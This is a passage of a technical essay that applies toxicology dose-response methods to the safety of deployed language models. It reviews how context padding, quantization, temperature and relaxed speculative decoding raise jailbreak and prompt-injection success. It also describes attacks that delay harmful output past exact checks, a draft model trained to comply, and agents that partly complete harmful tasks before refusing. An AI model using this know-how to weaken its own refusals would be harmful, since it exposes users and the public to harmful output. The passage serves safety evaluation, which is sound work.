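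*When Refusals Fail* mainly studied the effect of padding. It gave four models from 2025 harmful and harmless simulated tasks to carry out with software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to about 10 percent according to the abstract, or to half its original level according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks throughout.

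These refusal rates are a poor measure of harm because the padding also made some models much worse at carrying out tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast accepts up to 2 million tokens, but its score on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. It refused less often at that length, but it could no longer carry out the harmful tasks. The amount of each harmful task that the agent completes is a better response to measure.

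Counting refusals can also hide harm, because an agent may do part of a harmful task, such as gathering information for a fraud, before it refuses. Some agents refused only after they had begun to use their tools, and these late refusals made up a larger share in longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

The effect of padding depends on its content and position. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was unrelated fiction, less often with text on a related topic, less often still with random tokens, and least often with descriptions of other tasks. Padding placed after the task also did more damage than padding placed before it. Counting tokens therefore has the same weakness as counting bits, since equal doses can have different effects.

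### Relevant documents

Roig filled the context with documents that the model needed for its answers. The headline result is that the lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.2 percent at 32,000 tokens, 3.2 percent at 128,000 and 10.3 percent at 200,000. But these rates come from different groups of models. Only 11 of the 35 were tested at 200,000 tokens, and they did not include GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at both shorter lengths. Comparisons within a model are more reliable. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, by 0.7 to 62 percentage points. The table shows four of them, each at its best temperature for each length.

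| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

With 32,000 tokens as the baseline, GLM 4.6 has an extra risk of 7 percent at 128,000 tokens and 67 percent at 200,000. Fitting a Weibull curve to these results gives a benchmark dose for a 10 percent response of about 135,000 tokens, and a straight line between the two points gives about 131,000. If the risk rises abruptly instead, the true dose could be anywhere between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next-80B has an extra risk of only about 3 percent at 200,000 tokens, so its benchmark dose is beyond the tested range. GLM 4.7's risk fell before it rose, so testing only up to 128,000 tokens would have made longer contexts appear safer for that model.

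In a clinical test, the content of the text given to models mattered far more than its length. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. An error counted as high-risk if acting on the answer could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement.

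| Text added to the question | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Retrieved passages, up to the model's context limit | 74.0% | 10.6% |
| A short explanation by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |

Filling the context did not increase high-risk errors on average, but a single distracting sentence increased them by about a third, or fewer than two additional errors per 200 questions for a typical model. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so the 2.6 percent figure is a best case that a hospital could not expect to match. Models have different context limits, so filling the context gave them different doses.

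### Harmful requests in a long context

A long context can also contain the harmful request itself. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that the text stated outright with aims that the model had to infer from information in different parts of the text. It tested 15 models on the same 100 harmful aims in every condition. The table shows how often the models avoided fully carrying out the aim.

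| How the harmful aim appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Inferred, simplest case | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Inferred, hardest case | 52% | 40% | 40% |

With no added text, the rate fell by 40 points in the simplest case where the model had to infer the aim of the request. Adding 64,000 tokens to a request that stated its aim lowered the rate by 5 points, and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for more than half of that decline. The extra risk from 64,000 tokens was 5 percent when the request stated its aim and 25 percent in the simplest case where the model had to infer it. A developer who tested long contexts only with plainly harmful requests would therefore miss most of the effect of length.

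Nearly all of the decline occurred within the first 16,000 tokens. For the simplest inferred aims, a straight line between the results at zero and 64,000 tokens would predict a fall of about 4 points at 16,000, but the measured fall was 14. A straight line would therefore understate the risk at moderate context lengths.

Models varied widely around these averages. In the simplest inferred case, the rate fell from 91 to 44 percent for gpt-oss-120b but rose from 57 to 69 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increases may reflect confusion rather than caution, because an incomplete answer counted as safe. Confusion probably doesn't explain the low rates overall, since the models could accurately piece together harmless aims of the same kind. More reasoning effort made the models refuse more often, but it required more computation and did not eliminate the failures.

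### A dose measured in tokens

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* comes closest to a standard dose-response experiment on content. GPT-4o mini repeatedly continued a text that contained its own earlier output. Partway through, the experimenter inserted a dose of 20 to 400 tokens taken from the end of another run. The response was whether the text ended up in a different group of similar texts than an uninterrupted run did, so the experiment measured a change of direction rather than harm.

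Because the model sampled its tokens at a temperature of 0.8, even two uninterrupted runs from the same starting text ended in different groups 34.7 percent of the time. The original estimate that about 40 tokens produce the effect in half of runs includes this background rate, but converting the results to extra risk removes it.

| Tokens inserted | Runs that ended in a different group | Extra risk |
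|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 25% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 43% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 42% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 49% |

The dose that produces an extra risk of one half is therefore slightly above 400 tokens, about ten times the original estimate. The benchmark dose for a 10 percent response is about 20 tokens, but this is very uncertain because the lower confidence limit for the result at 20 tokens is 34.9 percent, barely above the background rate. The original estimate of 40 tokens is also uncertain, with an interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the starting texts came from only five families of prompts.

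Neutral text served as the control. In an earlier round of the experiment, inserting an unrelated encyclopedia-style passage changed the outcome in 22 to 26 percent of runs, no more than the background rate. The same amount of text did have an effect when it seemed to belong in the conversation.

The change was more likely to last when the loop kept more of its history. When the loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters, about 3,000 tokens, the inserted text soon dropped out of the context. With a 400-token insertion, about 36 percent of runs moved to a different group immediately and were still outside their original group at the end. When the loop kept its full history, about half of runs did so at the same dose, and 75 to 80 percent did at 1,500 tokens. Even if a longer context does no harm by itself, it can prolong the model's exposure to any harmful text that enters it, just as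 a chemical does more harm when the body clears it slowly.

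## Does drafting more tokens ahead make a model less safe?

Speculative decoding with a strict check of the draft model's tokens preserves the target model's probabilities exactly. A short proof shows that this is true however many tokens the draft model proposes at a time. Quantization, temperature and added context, by contrast, all change the probabilities from which a model picks its tokens.

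### Why an exact check leaves the output unchanged

In each round, the draft model writes k tokens, and the target model computes its own probabilities at every position in a single pass. The software then accepts or rejects each token from left to right. At the first rejection, it replaces that token and starts a new round. If it accepts all k tokens, it adds one more using the target's probabilities, so a round produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens.

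Let p(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and q(x) the target's, given the same text so far. The exact rule accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, q(x) / p(x)).

After a rejection, it draws the replacement from the residual, which is proportional to max(0, q(x) − p(x)).

The chance of proposing x and accepting it is p(x) × min(1, q(x)/p(x)), or min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection is whatever remains after adding this up over all tokens:

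1 − Σ min(p, q) = Σ max(0, q − p).

This is also the total that the residual must be divided by to make its probabilities add up to 1. The two cancel, so x arrives as a replacement with probability max(0, q(x) − p(x)). Adding both routes gives

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, q(x) − p(x)) = q(x).

For example, suppose the target model opens with a refusal 90 percent of the time and with compliance 10 percent, while a poorly trained draft model refuses 40 percent of the time and complies 60 percent. The software accepts every drafted refusal but only one in six drafted compliant openings (0.1 / 0.6), so 10 percent of all responses open with compliance. The remaining 50 percent of drafts are rejected and replaced with refusals drawn from the residual, which brings refusals to 90 percent.

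The proof applies at every position and does not depend on the draft length k, so a reply has the same distribution as one the target model wrote alone, whether k is 1 or 12. The draft length and the quality of the draft model affect only the speed. If the software accepts 80 percent of drafted tokens, an average round yields 3.7 tokens with k = 5 and 4.7 with k = 12, but k = 12 requires more than twice as much drafting. *BudgetDraft* (2026) found that longer drafts speed up generation at first, but the gain then levels off or shrinks. vLLM (2026) can now adjust how much of a draft it verifies at each step, so the depth may not be fixed.

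Exactness has limits in practice. The check reproduces the target as the operator serves it, including any damage from a quantized KV cache. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* warns that floating-point rounding and batch size can change outputs. Bugs can cause worse errors. *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (2025) tested two public programs that handle several requests at once and found that they produced corrupted text, such as repeated tokens, where ordinary decoding did not.

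### How to show that a setting has no effect

A study may find no significant difference only because it is too small, which is also the weakness of the NOAEL. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that any change is small. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the rate rose by at least the margin and that it fell by at least the margin. At the usual 5 percent level, the researcher can reject both when the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. A small study has a wide interval, so it can't show equivalence merely by failing to find a difference. The margin serves the same purpose as a benchmark response, and researchers should likewise choose it before seeing the data.

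Kadadekar tested speculative decoding at a temperature of zero, using a margin of 3 percentage points. At that temperature, the exact rule accepts a drafted token only if it is the target model's top choice. Three small target models, each with a smaller draft model from the same family, answered 953 prompts with and without drafting. Their refusal rates on AdvBench were 79, 97 and 98 percent, and drafting did not change them. Of 2,859 pairs of replies, 2,592 were identical. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding in the arithmetic, and only 10 of those pairs differed in their safety verdict.

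The verdict changed in 10 of 1,404 safety comparisons, so the true rate of change is probably no more than about 1.2 percent, allowing for chance. The net change can't exceed that rate, so for the safety tests combined it is well inside the margin.

The evidence from individual tests is weaker. Finding no changed verdicts in 100 prompts rules out only changes above about 3 points, and Kadadekar puts the smallest effect the study could reliably detect in each model pair at 7.4 to 8.3 points. One reported pass, on 120 jailbreak prompts, looks wrong. Switching to a different 16-bit number format moved one model's score from 40.8 to 43.5 percent. To keep the interval around that 2.7-point change below 3 points, the test would need at least about 7,900 prompts, even if every changed verdict went the same way.

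Kadadekar ran 420 safety prompts with drafts of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12 tokens. In the run with the 70-billion-parameter target, which had no target-only control, the safety rate varied by at most 0.36 percentage points across draft lengths. The estimated slope was zero, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.001 in log odds per drafted token. At the upper end of that interval, going from 1 token to 12 would change the rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The interval is about one-twentieth as wide as 2,100 independent answers would give, presumably because each prompt got nearly the same answer at every draft length.

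Kadadekar also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model to be harmful, using 12,800 pairs of answers with the labels for the better and worse answer swapped. On its own, the model then refused 2 percent of harmful requests, down from 93 percent. When it drafted for the unmodified 3-billion-parameter target, all 4,006 replies matched those written with the normal draft model, character for character. These replies came from only 953 distinct prompts, but the result is what the proof predicts. The acceptance rate would be a useful check that the altered model was in use, because it should fall when the draft model complies and the target refuses.

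The study did not cover temperatures above zero, other serving software, long conversations, or methods such as EAGLE and Medusa that can draft several alternative continuations at once. It may not have covered a looser check either, because the runs labelled "typical acceptance" probably used an exact check too. Those runs used a setting called "probabilistic", and vLLM lists no typical-acceptance setting. A later version of vLLM also offered no looser rules, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had to modify it to test them in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*.

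### What a relaxed check lets through

The two models' probabilities limit how many tokens an exact check can accept. In the earlier example, where the target complies 10 percent of the time and the draft model 60 percent, the limit is half. Relaxed verification raises the speed by accepting some tokens that the exact rule would reject. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) works out the output probabilities under several such rules. The table shows the same example under some of these rules and under another that adds a constant to the acceptance probability.

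| Rule | Drafted tokens accepted | Compliant openings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 10% |
| Add 0.2 to the acceptance probability | 62% | 22% |
| Aim for a mixture of 80% target and 20% draft | 60% | 20% |
| Let a token appear up to twice as often as the target would choose it | 60% | 20% |
| Accept any token at least a tenth as likely as the target's top choice | 100% | 60% |

The rules produce differently shaped dose-response curves. In a mixture, compliance rises in a straight line with the draft model's share. Under the last rule, which is similar to typical acceptance, compliance jumps. Once the compliant opening is likely enough to meet the cut-off, the software accepts it whenever the draft model proposes it, so the output follows the draft model's probabilities. Raising the cut-off from a tenth to an eighth would reduce compliant openings from 60 percent to zero.

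Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, describes a similar rule in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software. When the target would always take its top token, the software also accepts a drafted token whose probability is more than α times that of the top token. If a refusal outscores compliance by a margin m, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(−m) at a temperature of 1, so a compliant draft gets through when

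m < −ln α.

The rule overrides refusals with margins below −ln α, which is 0.69 at α = 0.5 and 2.3 at α = 0.1. −ln α works well as a dose because it is zero for the exact rule, and each prompt on which the draft model proposes compliance has its own threshold, just as each animal has its own tolerance.

Other serving software also offers relaxed checks. Sharma notes that SGLang has one, and Modular lists settings for typical acceptance and, separately, for relaxing acceptance while a model is reasoning.

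### How much safety a relaxed check costs

*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, by Yichi Zhang and colleagues, tested six relaxed methods on two model pairs. Qwen3-0.6B drafted for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3.2-1B drafted for Llama-3.1-8B. Both pairs drafted five tokens at a time at a temperature of zero. The tests used 200 jailbreak prompts, 200 prompt injections (instructions planted in text the model has to process), 164 programming problems and 200 mathematics problems. For each method, the researchers varied how loose the check was and used the acceptance rate, the share of drafted tokens accepted, as a nearly continuous dose.

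They measured the response as retained performance:

(score with drafting − draft model's score) / (target's score − draft model's score).

A value of 1 means the system performs as well as the target model alone, and 0 means it performs as well as the draft model. The table averages the relaxed results over all six methods and their settings.

| Test | Qwen, exact | Qwen, relaxed | Llama, exact | Llama, relaxed |
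|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Prompt injections | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Programming | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Drafting with the exact check should always score 1, but it scored 0.91 for Llama on jailbreaks, a difference of about 15 prompts out of 200. Rounding, the judge model or the software could have caused this. Any such error should affect both exact and relaxed drafting, so exact drafting is a better control than the target model alone. Compared with exact drafting, relaxed checks lowered scores by 0.22 to 0.24 on the two security tests and by 0.06 to 0.12 on programming and mathematics.

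In raw rates, jailbreaks against Qwen succeeded 9 percent of the time with exact drafting and 26 percent with relaxed drafting. For Llama, the rates were 16 and 34 percent. The extra risk is about 18 percent for Qwen and 22 percent for Llama. These figures are averages over mild and aggressive settings, so they don't describe any one configuration. They also depend on the draft models, which on their own resisted only 20 percent of the jailbreaks for Qwen and 11 percent for Llama. A draft model that refused as reliably as the target should increase the risk less.

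Kadadekar argued that at a temperature of zero, even typical acceptance nearly requires an exact match. These results show that a temperature of zero doesn't make relaxed checks safe in general.

Security also fell at milder settings. With several methods, Zhang and colleagues saw it start to decline at an acceptance rate of about 0.3, while performance on programming and mathematics didn't decline until about 0.7. If an operator loosened the check until scores on ordinary benchmarks fell, the model would already have lost some resistance to attacks.

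That pattern may not hold for larger models or harder tasks. With a 32-billion-parameter target model, retained performance was 0.73 on jailbreaks and 0.65 on programming. With a 70-billion-parameter target, it was 0.57 and 0.50. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* found that one relaxed method lowered accuracy by 0.38 points on GSM8K, the source of Zhang and colleagues' mathematics problems, but by 6.67 points on harder competition problems. Easy benchmarks can therefore make a relaxed check appear to affect only safety.

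The acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of dose, because it isn't zero under an exact check. It is higher when the two models agree, which does no harm, and *BudgetDraft* found that it generally falls as drafts get longer. The increase over the exact check's acceptance rate on the same prompts would be a better measure. In the two-token example, this increase equals the rise in compliance under every rule in the table. The methods' own settings can't replace this measure because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the same number means something different in each method.

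Relaxing the check may not even save much time. Wang and colleagues tested five relaxed rules at their loosest settings, in 360 combinations of rule, model pair and task. On average, the rules accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per round as exact checking, but the replies were 1.54 times as long. In 114 combinations, the target model ran more often than it did with exact checking.

### Why the first few tokens matter most

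Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a relaxed check can change a test score:

change in score ≤ Σ (shift in probabilities at position t) × (sensitivity of the score to the token at t).

In their measurements, the relaxed checks shifted the probabilities most at the start of a reply. Security scores were also most sensitive there, since the opening tokens largely determine whether a reply refuses or complies. Programming and mathematics scores depended more evenly on the whole reply, because a mistake at any step can spoil the answer.

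They therefore propose using the exact check for the first L tokens of each reply and the relaxed check afterwards, much as Howard and colleagues protect refusals at high temperatures by starting the reply at temperature zero. For Qwen, checking only the first token exactly raised retained performance on jailbreaks from 0.78 to 1.05. For Llama, the same change raised it only from 0.68 to 0.72, but checking the first four tokens exactly raised it to 1.00 and cut the jailbreak success rate from 34 to about 8 percent. Average speed on these prompts hardly changed. Prompt injections were harder to stop, and with four tokens checked exactly, retained performance reached about 0.91 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama.

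An attacker could try to delay the harmful part of a reply until the exact checks end. Zhang and colleagues tested this with injections that told the model to repeat the original question first, while the software checked the first 12 tokens exactly. The share of attacks that failed still rose from 41.5 to 60.5 percent for Qwen and from 36 to 55 percent for Llama. These shares were close to those for the target alone, which were 62.5 percent for Qwen and 58 percent for Llama. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the draft and target models disagree more about what should follow an opening that matches the target's, so the relaxed check accepts fewer drafted tokens.

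### Does depth matter once the check is relaxed?

If a relaxed rule accepts a drafted token x with probability a(x) and draws replacements from a distribution R, the probability that x appears in the output is

p(x)a(x) + (1 − Σ p(u)a(u)) × R(x),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The draft length k doesn't appear here either. At a fixed degree of relaxation, a token that the draft model proposes is equally risky in a draft of 3 or 12.

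Draft depth can still have a small effect because a fully accepted draft is followed by an extra token, which usually comes from the target's own probabilities. If the software accepts every drafted token, the target generates every second token when k = 1 but only one in 13 when k = 12. This should matter little for a model like Qwen, whose safety depends mostly on the first token of a reply, because that token is drafted at any depth. Llama's safety depends on the first four tokens. With k = 1, the target would generate the second and fourth, so very short drafts might be somewhat safer for Llama.

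Zhang and colleagues varied the draft length from 3 to 8 tokens, but reported only how much the stricter early checks helped. The gain in retained performance on jailbreaks stayed between 0.26 and 0.28, so the checks work at each of these lengths. The attack success rate could still have changed with draft length, both with and without the checks. A direct test would keep the relaxation rule constant, increase the draft length from 1, and compare the attack success rate with that of exact drafting at each length.

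Operators could also create a link between draft length and harm. Longer drafts usually lower the acceptance rate, so an operator who drafts further ahead may loosen the acceptance check to compensate. Attacks would then succeed more often as the draft length k rose, and researchers who recorded only k would mistake the effect of the looser check for an effect of draft length.

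## What happens when several settings change at once?

Operators often change several settings together. A chatbot on a laptop may use 4-bit weights, a compressed KV cache and a temperature of 0.8, and a busy server may add speculative decoding. A developer who has measured the extra risk of each setting separately still needs a way to predict the risk of the combination. Toxicologists have the same problem with polluted air and water, which contain many chemicals. They mainly use two models to predict the combined effect.

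### Dose addition and response independence

Dose addition treats the agents as dilutions of one another. Suppose four tablets of one brand of painkiller, or eight weaker tablets of another brand of the same drug, are just enough to cause harm. Two of the strong tablets plus four of the weak ones should then be just enough too. *Isobologram analysis of triple therapies* gives the general formula, which for two agents is

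d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1,

where d is the amount of each agent in the combination and D is the amount that would cause the same effect alone. If D is the benchmark dose, a sum above 1 means that the combination exceeds the benchmark response.

Response independence assumes that the agents cause harm through unrelated processes. If their extra risks are a and b, the extra risk of the combination is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

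Suppose 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.7 each amount to 0.6 of their own benchmark dose for a 1 percent extra risk. Each setting passes alone, but under dose addition the fractions add up to 1.2, so the combination fails. Under response independence, the result depends on the risk at 0.6 of the benchmark dose, which depends on the shape of the curve. The table assumes that both settings follow a Weibull curve with the same k.

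| k | Each setting alone | Both, response independence | Both, dose addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70% | 1.40% | 1.14% |
| 1 | 0.60% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 0.43% | 1.72% |

With k at 3, each setting alone would look harmless in almost any safety test. Together, they stay well within the benchmark under response independence but exceed it under dose addition. When k is 1, the two models give the same predictions. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* found a similar pattern in simulations. When judged by response independence, drug pairs that followed dose addition seemed to weaken each other if their curves were shallow and to strengthen each other if their curves were steep.

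*Analysis of drug combinations* gives the extreme example of a drug that produces 25 percent of its full effect at 4 units and 91 percent at 8 units. Someone who takes 4 units from each of two bottles of this drug has taken 8 units and gets 91 percent of the full effect, but response independence predicts only 44 percent. Some pharmacologists prefer dose addition for this reason. *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, however, argues that neither model applies universally, because each assumes a particular mechanism.

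Chemicals with similar effects can do harm together even when each seems harmless. In *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, researchers exposed fish to several oestrogen-like chemicals, each at a concentration that had no effect alone, and the mixture produced an effect of more than 50 percent. Regulators usually start by assuming dose addition. It is the EPA's default for mixtures (EPA, 2024) and also a default assumption in EFSA's guidance, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA publishes mixtures methodology*.

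Dose addition also seems the more natural starting point for language models, because precision, temperature and relaxed verification can all affect the same choice between refusing and complying. If rounding error acts as random noise on a refusal's margin, its variance adds to the variance of the sampling noise. Dose addition would then hold, with noise power as the dose of rounding and the square of the temperature as the dose of sampling. But rounding error can also push consistently in one direction, and a push towards refusal would offset some of the harm from another setting.

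Dose addition needs a way to convert one dose into another. KL divergence from the original model is a promising basis for converting between two quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Almeida Felicio found that, at a given divergence, AWQ and GPTQ copies changed the model's top token about equally often, with average deviations from a common curve of under half a percent. This conversion may not work for harm, since two formats can change equally many answers but push them in opposite directions.

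### Nine models, three precisions, six temperatures

Prasad and Pal (2026) tested combinations of precision and temperature in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They ran nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1 at each precision. They report results for 161 of the 162 possible configurations, with 2,000 responses per configuration and about 322,000 in total. Six models served as judges.

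With four-bit weights, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest harm was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at baseline, where attack success rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent, an extra risk of about 21 percent. Higher temperatures sometimes changed average attack success only modestly but made decisions much less stable. The flip rate reached 53.0 percent at a temperature of 1, compared with 13 to 24 percent in the four models that Larsen tested at that temperature.

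The results for 4-bit weights are more reassuring than those of Kadadekar, who found that three of five AWQ copies refused much less often. The studies used different models and measures, so both could be right. Prasad and Pal changed both the quantization method and the precision, so either could explain a difference between their 8-bit and 4-bit results.

To test whether the settings make each other worse, they calculated a "Compound Degradation Index". Factorial studies, which test combinations of several factors, usually define an interaction as

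I = P(both) − [P(0) + Δ(precision) + Δ(temperature)],

where P is the rate of harm and each Δ is the change in that rate when only one setting changes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a three-factor version to study 27 combinations of prompt instructions. Prasad and Pal describe negative values as sub-additive, so their index presumably has the same form. It ran from −0.195 to +0.045. Read this way, attack success under both changes ranged from 19.5 points below the sum of the separate effects to 4.5 points above it.

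An index of this kind assumes that the effects of settings add up when the settings don't interact, which differs from both dose addition and response independence. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) rejects this assumption for drug effects because they can't exceed 100 percent. Compliance rates have the same limit. If two settings each raise compliance from 0 to 60 percent, their effects add up to 120 percent. Response independence predicts 84 percent, so the index would be −0.36 even though the settings act independently.

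This problem is small when the effects are small. If a higher temperature harmed SmolLM3-3B as much as 4-bit weights did, adding the two effects would give 53.5 percent, while response independence would predict 49.7 percent, an index of −0.04. From a baseline of zero, two independent settings would each have to raise attack success by 44 points to produce an index of −0.195. The most negative values therefore probably have another cause.

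The largest positive value, +4.5 points, is weak evidence that the settings compound. For a model with an attack success rate near 20 percent, chance gives each value of the index a 95 percent interval of about ±3.5 points, assuming 2,000 independent replies per configuration. The grid also allows up to 90 comparisons, so one of them could easily reach +4.5 by chance. But for a model with a rate near 2 percent, the interval would be only about ±1.2 points, and an extra 4.5 points would more than triple the rate.

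### How borderline prompts can hide compounding

The model with two possible openings, a refusal and a compliant answer, suggests why the index might be negative. Suppose 4-bit rounding lowers every refusal's margin by 2 and the operator also raises the temperature from 0 to 1.

| Chance of a compliant opening | Firm refusal (margin 4) | Borderline refusal (margin 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | 0% |
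| 4-bit weights only | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1 only | 1.8% | 27% |
| Both | 12% | 73% |
| Both, minus the sum of the separate effects | +10 points | −54 points |

The two changes compound strongly on the firm refusal. Quantization has no visible effect at a temperature of zero, but it makes failure more than six times as likely at a temperature of 1. On the borderline refusal, quantization alone causes compliance every time, and a higher temperature can only turn some of those answers back into refusals. If more than about 16 percent of the prompts in a test set are borderline, the average index is negative. A developer could then report that the changes are sub-additive even though the risk on firmly refused requests, which may include the most dangerous ones, had multiplied.

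Kaya's data fit the idea that quantization and temperature mostly change the same borderline answers. At a temperature of zero, 4-bit quantization changed the verdict on 18.0 percent of forced-start prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Two runs of the same 16-bit weights at a temperature of 0.7 gave different verdicts on 15.1 and 18.9 percent, respectively. A 16-bit run and a 4-bit run at 0.7 differed on 18.1 and 19.4 percent, far less than the sum of the separate effects. Quantization still made Qwen's individual answers less predictable under sampling, raising the average variance of its verdicts on the same prompt from 0.075 to 0.103.

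A sub-additive combination can still be unsafe, and even less safe than one of the changes alone. For example, if a higher temperature alone raised SmolLM3-3B's attack success by 10 points and the index were −0.05, attack success with both changes would be 41 percent, compared with 36 percent with 4-bit weights alone.

Prasad and Pal's result is good evidence against a general rule that quantization and temperature amplify each other in models like these, at 4 bits or more and temperatures up to 1. It provides little evidence about lower precisions, larger models or other pairs of settings. The KV cache is the most worrying omission, because Xu and colleagues saw refusals collapse when they compressed the cache and left the weights at 16 bits. If dose addition holds for weights and cache, a model that still refuses with a 3-bit cache and 16-bit weights could stop refusing with the same cache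 and 4-bit weights. An experiment that varies only weight precision and temperature can't detect this.

### Steering a quantized model

*Steering Under Compression* looked for an interaction between quantization and activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state. The researchers steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits, calculating a new vector for each precision. They measured the length of the models' reasoning and, in three models, the sentiment of the text.

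Quantization barely changed the curve for reasoning length. At all three precisions, steering towards longer reasoning lengthened it gradually until the model ran on to the token limit. Steering the other way shortened it by only 12 to 30 percent before the model began to return nothing. The range of steering strengths that worked reliably varied far more between models than between precisions. It was −4 to +4 for Mistral-7B and −40 to +40 for Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization also changed the steering vectors little. Their cosine similarity to the 16-bit vectors was at least 0.945, where 1 means the same direction.

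The researchers also compared how much steering reduced mathematical accuracy at 16, 8 and 4 bits when its effect on sentiment was the same. The average reduction at 8 bits differed from the 16-bit reduction by −1.0 percentage point, with a 90 percent interval from −2.6 to +0.7, which is within their equivalence margin of 3 points. The 4-bit result was inconclusive, with a difference of −1.7 points and an interval from −6.7 to +3.3.

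An interaction can look favourable because one setting has already lowered performance, as happened with Mistral. Steering reduced its accuracy by 8 points less at 4 bits than at 16. But in the length experiment, its accuracy without steering had already fallen from 54.5 to 36.5 percent at 4 bits, so steering had less accuracy left to remove. The study supports the idea that one setting can leave another's dose-response curve unchanged, but it doesn't yet support this for safety, because the researchers dropped refusal from their planned outcomes.

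### Testing fewer combinations

The number of configurations in a grid grows quickly as settings are added. Five weight precisions, four cache precisions, six temperatures, five context lengths and three verification rules make 1,800 configurations for each model, 100 times as many as in Prasad and Pal's design. Running 2,000 prompts on each configuration would produce 3.6 million replies, many with very long contexts. Testing several 4-bit formats would increase the total further.

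Interactions also take more prompts to measure than single effects, because an interaction estimate combines the random errors of four rates instead of two. At rates of 5 to 6 percent, detecting a one-point interaction takes about 16,000 prompts in each of four configurations, while detecting a one-point rise takes about 8,000 in each of two.

A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen part of the grid. Suppose a developer gives each of the five settings two levels, baseline and changed, which makes 32 combinations. The developer can test just 16 of them: the baseline, the ten with two changes and the five with four changes. The results are enough to estimate the average rate, the effect of each setting and the interaction of every pair, since 1 + 5 + 10 = 16. Every reply contributes to every estimate, so the developer can detect a one-point interaction in any pair with about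 4,100 prompts per combination. Testing the baseline, each change alone and each pair would take four times as many prompts for the same precision.

The saving depends on assuming that three-way interactions are negligible, because this design can't distinguish the interaction between two settings from the interaction among the other three. Testing each setting at only two levels also can't show whether its curve bends.

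A response-surface design adds intermediate levels and fits a curved surface, such as

log odds of harm = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where x is the dose of each setting and the last sum runs over all pairs. With five settings, the equation has 21 coefficients, and a standard design can estimate them from 27 configurations. The surface is smooth, however, so it would blur a sudden collapse like Gemma-2-9B's between a 3-bit and a 2-bit cache. It also needs doses that vary by degree, so the developer would have to fit a separate surface for each quantization format.

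Anceschi, Huayta and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Additivity of Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-Induced Neurotoxicity in Caenorhabditis elegans Assays*, used a design that concentrates on informative combinations. They first exposed worms separately to lead and to benzo[a]pyrene, a pollutant from burning fuel. They used the resulting dose-response curves to choose mixtures in several fixed proportions, then raised the total dose of each mixture step by step. Across 7,558 scores of damage to single neurons, the mixtures did much more harm than a version of dose addition predicted and moderately more than response independence did. The excess was concentrated where a moderate dose of benzo[a]pyrene was combined with a high dose of lead, so a single average over all the mixtures would have understated it.

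A developer could likewise measure each setting's curve first, then test mixtures whose dose fractions add up to between about 0.5 and 1.5. Dose addition predicts that a mixture will reach the benchmark response when its fractions add up to 1. If a mixture reaches that response at a sum well below 1, the settings are compounding, and the developer can add tests around that mixture.

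## How would a limit be derived, and could it be enforced?

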